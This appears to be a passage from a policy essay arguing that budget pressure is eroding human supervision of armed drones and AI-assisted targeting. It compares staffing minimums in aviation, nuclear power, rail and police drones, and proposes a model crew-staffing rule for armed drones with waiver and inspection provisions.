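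Officials also feel less pressure from errors that nobody counts. In May 2026 Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after 13,629 munitions were used, and that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. The Pentagon had stopped work on its own database of civilian harm in 2025.

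The effects of staffing cuts can go unmeasured in the same way. The law requires the defense secretary to analyze the effects before reducing planned civilian staff. GAO found that 11 of the 14 components it examined had done some analysis, but some had not consistently done what the law required. The Pentagon agreed to collect lessons from the 2025 cuts.

### A rule that stayed while its staff left

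The conclusion of the argument is that supervision shrinks while the force still appears to meet the rules. The civilian-harm program is the clearest recent example of both happening together, although its staff advise on operations and do not supervise weapons directly.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and to run the Civilian Protection Center. A 2022 plan set out 133 actions to meet 11 objectives. An evaluation by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of them by February 2025. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed closing or greatly reducing the center. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement to run it.

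By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals and the law was unchanged, but the staff had gone. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, and the Army had stopped funding the casualty database, which was due to begin operating in October 2025. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another did not want to spend resources on a program that might change.

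The center still nominally exists, with seven civilians and two service members, and no one had to rewrite the policy or publicly defend a lower staffing level. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not comply with its own policy and recommended a plan to ensure it obeyed the law, but the policy chief saw no need for one. The Joint Staff replied that the department's components were still meeting their legal requirements.

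Wes Bryant, who led its civilian harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, told The Intercept that officials kept it mostly so they could say they were following the law. He has reason to be bitter, but a serving official agreed with him.

Some of the problems predate the cuts. Officials from 14 components told the inspector general that they had struggled to hire and train qualified people, and the committee took until December 2024 to assign lead offices for the plan's actions. A partial reversal has been under discussion since April 2026, when the policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a program of 70 full-time staff, but no decision seems to be public yet.

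There is much less evidence of the same pattern among the crews and analysts who supervise armed aircraft. GAO's last detailed count of Reaper crews dates from 2019, and nothing published since shows that the Air Force has reduced their number. The case makes it plausible that budget pressure will reduce supervision by weapon crews, but does not prove it.

### Deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command

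The Autonomous Warfare Command may provide a more direct test. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star commander. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) had reported a similar proposal in the Senate committee's defense bill that June.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the project's two leaders issued a memo on November 30 setting deadlines. They were to send the services directions on career fields for robotics by December 4 and consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31. The Pentagon must give the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to begin initial operations by October 1.

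Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, and Defense Daily described congressional support as tenuous. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Funding is also uncertain. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. By December the bill appeared to have reached a dead end.

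A command with a fixed opening date and doubtful funding will find it easier to buy drones than to train instructors. The memo describes the command's mission as "scalable, cost-effective" systems and winning the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It does not mention supervision, but a one-sentence mission statement might leave that out anyway.

The early attention to career fields is encouraging, because the Air Force was slow to create one for its Predator pilots. A staffing officer should check whether the services' plans include a number of operators and instructors for each unit, or only a job title.

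### Speed and jamming

In missile defense and in attacks under jamming, human supervision may disappear whatever the budget. Extra staff would not help in these cases, so the budget argument does not apply.

Budget pressure does apply when decisions must be made quickly but there is still time for a person to check each one. Suppose software proposes 60 strikes an hour and a proper check takes four minutes, which makes 240 minutes of checking every hour. If each reviewer is busy 70 percent of the time, the force needs six on duty. If it takes ten people to staff each seat, the force needs 60 in all. If the software doubles its output, the force needs 120.

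A commander can meet that demand by hiring the extra 60 people, accepting fewer proposals or checking each one for less time. Only the last choice has no immediate drawback. Faster targeting therefore adds to the pressure on supervision, because more people are needed to keep the checks as careful as before. Mysyshyn told the commission that AI had already cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

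### Signs an inspector could check

Serious errors are too rare, and the Pentagon counts them too poorly, to show early on that supervision is declining. An inspector can learn more from routine records.

| Sign | What to ask for | When to worry | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers | Every exception to a crew, training or inspection standard, with its end date | The unit renews them instead of filling posts | Senior airmen certified control stations in 2026 |
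| Empty posts | People in post and authorized posts over five years | The gap closes because officials removed the posts | The test office's cut from 126 authorized posts |
| Shortened training | Hours in the course and hours taught | Crews qualify without the missing lessons | A fifth of the Holloman course went untaught in 2019 |
| Approvals per hour | The time of each decision and the reviewer's name | The pace leaves too little time for a proper check | No public figures |
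| Rejection rates | Proposals that reviewers refused or sent back | The rate falls as the queue grows | No public figures |
| Aircraft per operator | The number in official tests and in daily use | Daily use is higher | No public figures |
| Oversight meetings | Dates of the last meeting and the last public report | They stop without an announcement | The civilian-harm committee's last meeting, in December 2024 |

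Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A waiver may cover a capable person for a few weeks, and a shorter course may have dropped lessons on equipment the force no longer uses. Vacancy rates need particular care because officials can lower them by reducing the target number of posts. The test office's 45 civilian posts were 36 percent of the earlier 126 but 15 more than Hegseth's order allowed, so an inspector who saw only the later target would find no shortage.

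Approvals per hour are the most direct measure of the time available for each check. With four-minute checks and the same 70 percent limit, one reviewer can handle about ten proposals an hour. A reviewer who logs 30 approvals an hour has at most two minutes for each, even without a break. Four minutes is only an example, so the inspector should first time several careful checks of the same kind of target.

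Rejection rates are informative only over many decisions. If about one proposal in ten should be rejected, a careful reviewer would still approve 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time, but would approve 100 in a row less than once in 30,000 attempts. A run that long suggests either that the proposals have become much better or that the reviewer has stopped checking. To tell which, a unit can put known mistakes, such as a school on an old list of military sites, into its exercises and record how many its reviewers catch when rested, when tired and when the queue is long.

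## Writing a minimum staffing rule that lasts

An inspector can report that reviewers are rushing their checks, but the unit has to fly less only if a rule requires it. A staffing floor is such a rule. It sets a minimum number of people, or a maximum number of vehicles per person, and requires operations to stop or shrink when that limit is not met. The rules on human control over weapons contain no staffing floor. Airlines, nuclear plants, railroads and civil drone operators all work under one, and in each field somebody has recently tried to lower it.

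### Two pilots in an airliner

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights with more than nine passenger seats and on all jets. One of them may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone for two hours or more of the cruise while the other slept, which would allow long-haul flights to carry fewer pilots.

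EASA required the new arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) looked for proof of this for the agency, using earlier research, interviews, a survey and two experiments in Airbus simulators. They cited a simulation in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and they found no sensor that could detect incapacitation as reliably as a pilot could. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

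The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", partly because the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. One experiment found that recent sleep did not affect how crews performed, but it had few participants. That result might have helped the manufacturers if EASA had needed to prove the smaller crew dangerous, but the smaller crew had to be proved safe, and the result was too weak for that.

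EASA accepted the conclusion and will first develop new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027, so the two-pilot minimum will probably last until at least 2030. But the case is a weak test of whether a staffing minimum can withstand financial pressure, because Rutten and colleagues expected smaller crews to bring no economic benefit unless regulators also lengthened pilots' duty hours.

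### Three operators for 12 reactors

US nuclear regulations set the number of licensed operators on site according to how many reactors are running, and a single reactor normally needs four. NuScale, which designs small reactors, proposed running up to 12 reactors from one control room with three operators. It also wanted to drop the shift technical advisor, who gives engineering advice during an accident. The staff and commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had earlier supported keeping that post.

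According to the NRC, NuScale argued that its reactors depended less on operators' actions, its control room had better displays and senior operators were now better qualified. The commission's reviewers had also examined NRC filings from 2016 describing NuScale's test of a staffing plan and the results. In reviewing the 12-reactor design, NRC staff judged that automation kept the workload manageable but could introduce new kinds of error.

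The reviewers also made NuScale state how many reactors the crew could run and that its members had to be on site. Otherwise, a plant owner might have tried to count an operator at home as part of the crew or use the same three people for a larger plant.

NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists June 2, 2021 as the date of the approved version. Power Magazine describes a newer NuScale design with up to six reactors, but a company that wants one must still apply to build and operate it, so the three-person crew has no record yet in a commercial plant. Crews may be smaller still for very small reactors, since the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 rule for them, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) in *GURU*.

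### Two people on a train

US train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No federal rule set a minimum. Before 2024, a railroad could switch to one-person crews without assessing the risk or telling the Federal Railroad Administration, according to METRO Magazine.

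In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A federal court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA adopted the minimum in April 2024.

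The 2024 rule (eCFR, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*) moved the burden of proof from the regulator to the railroad. A large freight railroad that wants a one-person crew must show that it would be "as safe or safer" than two people. It has to list every task, say who or what will perform it, and assess the hazards. The FRA publishes the request, takes comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120. It can reopen an approval, and the railroad must report accidents and lost communications every year. Smaller railroads that carry no hazardous cargo need only notify the FRA and adopt certain safety procedures.

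Six railroads and two trade groups sued. The industry objected that there was little evidence connecting crew size to safety, Trains magazine reported. The railroads also complained that the FRA had ignored the labor cost of a second person. The court rejected their case on August 11, 2026. Allowing exceptions helped the rule survive. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the judges gave the labor cost less weight partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews.

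One judge dissented, believing that the FRA's evidence did not justify a minimum crew (Reuters, *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*). In September the industry asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). Meanwhile, railroads have begun to use the exception process. PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) summarizes a notice inviting comments on First Coast Railroad's request for an exception. The engineers' union, BLET, wants permanent protection, which is understandable given the FRA's changes of position since 2016.

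### One police pilot and four drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally lets a pilot fly only one small drone at a time. In September 2025 it allowed a Las Vegas police pilot to oversee four, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues* (2026), a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA then created a faster process for public safety agencies and approved 12 more, including the police in New York City and San Francisco.

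Skydio's stated reason was that staffing is the main obstacle to larger drone programs. The FAA asked applicants how a pilot could supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Skydio cited its software, which steers the drones around obstacles, shows them all on one screen and lets the pilot pause or recall them together. The drones generally stay below 200 feet or close to buildings, where crewed aircraft rarely fly.

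The article contains no measurements of pilots' workload, and Skydio profits when agencies fly more drones. Several of the uses the article describes are also easier than one would expect from the ratio. In one, a second drone flies itself to an incident to replace one with a low battery. In another, the first drone flies home while the pilot turns to a new call. In both cases the pilot concentrates on one scene. The approvals are little evidence about whether one person could follow suspects in four places at once.

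### What the floors have in common

| Field | Number | Outside regulator | Test for a smaller crew | What the public can see | Without an approved exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European airliners | Two pilots | EASA | At least as safe as two pilots | Research reports | The flight may not operate |
| US reactors | Depends on the number of reactors | NRC | A tested staffing plan | Review documents without company secrets | The owner breaks a condition of its license |
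| US trains | Two people | FRA | As safe as two people, or safer | Requests, comments and decisions | The train may not run |
| US small drones | One per pilot | FAA | An explanation of how the pilot will cope | Company announcements, at least | The second drone may not fly |
| Air Force Reapers | Ten crews per combat line | None | None | Occasional audits | No fixed consequence |

A number alone doesn't make a staffing minimum last. The Air Force also has one, a minimum of ten crews, but it set that minimum itself and can lower, waive or ignore it. In the civil cases, an organization that would not benefit from the savings decides whether the crew can shrink.

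The minimum crew requirement changed fastest for police drones, where the known test for changing it was the least demanding. That may have been reasonable, because a small unarmed drone can do much less damage than an airliner or a freight train. Four cases are also too few to show which condition matters most. The rail case is the best evidence on the burden of proof, because the same agency, with little data on one-person crews, abandoned the minimum in 2019 and adopted it five years later.

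### A model rule for armed drones

The limits below are based on the capacity estimates and the few trials of multi-aircraft control. Nobody has tested them together, so a force should treat them as starting points.

| Work | Most aircraft per pilot | Sensor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Transit, with nobody under surveillance | Four | One on call |
| Routine surveillance, with no attack expected | Two | One for each aircraft |
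| Watching people who may become targets | One | One |
| Attack | One | One |

The limit of four aircraft per operator in transit matches the Predator trials and the police waivers, and is below the estimate of six. The limit for quiet missions is two, the larger number that kept operators below overload in McGrogan and Schneider's model. An operator watching a possible target is limited to one aircraft because looking away for even a minute can mean missing a child entering a house.

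The rest of the rule could read as follows:

1. The limit changes as soon as the work does. A pilot with two aircraft who finds a possible target must pass the other one on.
2. A crew handles one attack at a time. From accepting a strike request until it has reported the result, it may not control another aircraft or accept another request.
3. The crew that has been watching the target keeps it, and a standby crew takes the other aircraft within five minutes. If nobody can take them, the crew does not attack. If the target itself must change hands, the new crew reviews the video before firing and the old crew stays in contact until the attack ends.
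4. A squadron has at least ten qualified people for every seat it keeps filled around the clock, including standby seats. Unfilled posts do not count. A squadron with fewer than ten per seat has 90 days to recover or give up a line, and one with fewer than eight gives up a line within a week.
5. A commander may exceed the limits on aircraft per pilot for one mission to protect troops under fire, but may not suspend the one-attack limit. The commander reports the exception to the Pentagon's inspector general within 72 hours.
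6. Only the secretary of the service may grant any other waiver, for at most 30 days. The secretary informs the inspector general and the armed services committees of Congress within a week, and publishes the number of waivers every year.
7. A service that wants a higher permanent limit must show that its crews judge targets at least as well as crews with one aircraft. The Pentagon's operational test office designs the test. A change in software, mission or staffing that could affect the result requires a new one.

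The hand-off rule draws on the airline experiments, whose procedure kept a newly woken pilot out of all decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found the procedure hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic. A rule requiring a new drone crew to wait 15 minutes before firing would probably fail for the same reason. The hand-off rule avoids most of this problem by leaving the target with the crew that already knows it.

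Counting people per seat closes the loophole that the Air Force's minimum leaves for multi-aircraft control. A squadron with 44 pilots and five lines, each with its own pilot's seat, would have 8.8 pilots per seat. It would have 90 days to find six more pilots or give up a line. Giving up a line would leave 11 per seat. With 39 pilots, it would have 7.8 per seat and would have to give up a line within a week.

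The model rule would still save some pilots. On four lines of routine surveillance, two pilots could each fly two aircraft while a third stood by, so the force would fill three seats instead of four. That would free ten pilots for every four lines, or 150 over 60 lines, about 1.5 percent of the whole team. If half the lines were used to watch possible targets, the saving would fall to 75 pilots. The three pilots could carry out two attacks at once, with the standby pilot looking after the other two aircraft, but a third attack would have to wait.

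### Objections to fixed numbers

Critics of a fixed limit on aircraft per pilot can point to Wing's simulations, in which pilots supervised delivery drones. Adams and colleagues wrote that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. A limit of four would have ruled out Wing's sessions with 76 drones. A limit written for the Reaper could likewise block the use of better software in ten years.

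The alternative is a performance standard, which might require that operators be busy no more than 70 percent of the time or that they notice a set share of the problems in a test. Adams and colleagues wanted their data to help develop a standard for evaluating similar systems. A performance standard would let a force with good automation use fewer people and would stop a force with bad automation from operating even if it met the minimum staffing number.

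Workload alone is a poor standard, because pilots with time to spare can still miss a change, as most of Wing's pilots did. Testing what operators notice is better, but no practical test can measure very rare errors. If a crew makes no grave errors in *n* independent decisions, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a rate of one grave error in 100 decisions therefore takes about 300 decisions without one, and ruling out one in 5,000 takes about 15,000. For this reason, the test has to use many difficult cases and compare crews with several aircraft against crews with one.

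A performance standard is also hard to enforce during routine operations. An inspector can read the number of aircraft per pilot from a flight log, but measuring workload means fitting the crew with sensors. The model rule therefore sets numerical limits for daily operations and requires a performance test to change them. NuScale similarly submitted a staffing plan instead of asking the NRC to abolish the minimum.

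### Objections from war

Military officers can object that an enemy won't follow the rule. Civil staffing minimums bind every competitor, so a railroad that must keep two people on each train does not lose business to a rival running with one. An air force that sets its own minimum has no such protection, so it will face more pressure to abandon the rule during a war.

The rule restricts what each crew may do, so a force can still fly as many aircraft as it has crews for. The law of war also binds a force whatever its enemy does. But the one-attack limit makes massed strikes harder to staff. If 100 aircraft attack at the same moment, the force needs 100 crews. An air force with 600 pilots on 60 lines could manage that for one night by calling in off-duty pilots, but keeping 100 seats filled around the clock would take 1,000 pilots.

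That cost may be too high for attacks on warships or radar sites with few civilians nearby. A service could ask for a separate limit for those targets and run a separate test to support it. The rule should not cover automatic defense against incoming missiles. Neither exception justifies letting one crew attack several villages at once.

Secrecy is a manageable problem for a staffing rule. The Pentagon could give inspectors the classified figures for each squadron and publish only totals, much as the NRC reviewed NuScale's confidential material and published documents without it. GAO has already published how many pilots and instructors the Air Force lacked, including the vacancies at a named training base.

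Enforcement is harder, because no outside regulator can ground a Reaper squadron the way the FRA can forbid a one-person train. The inspector general can only make recommendations, and the Pentagon's policy chief rejected its advice on the civilian-harm program. The test office would need more people to run the tests. Congress could write the limits into law and withhold money from a service that broke them. Without such a law, the same official would grant waivers and be responsible for the budget that benefited from them.
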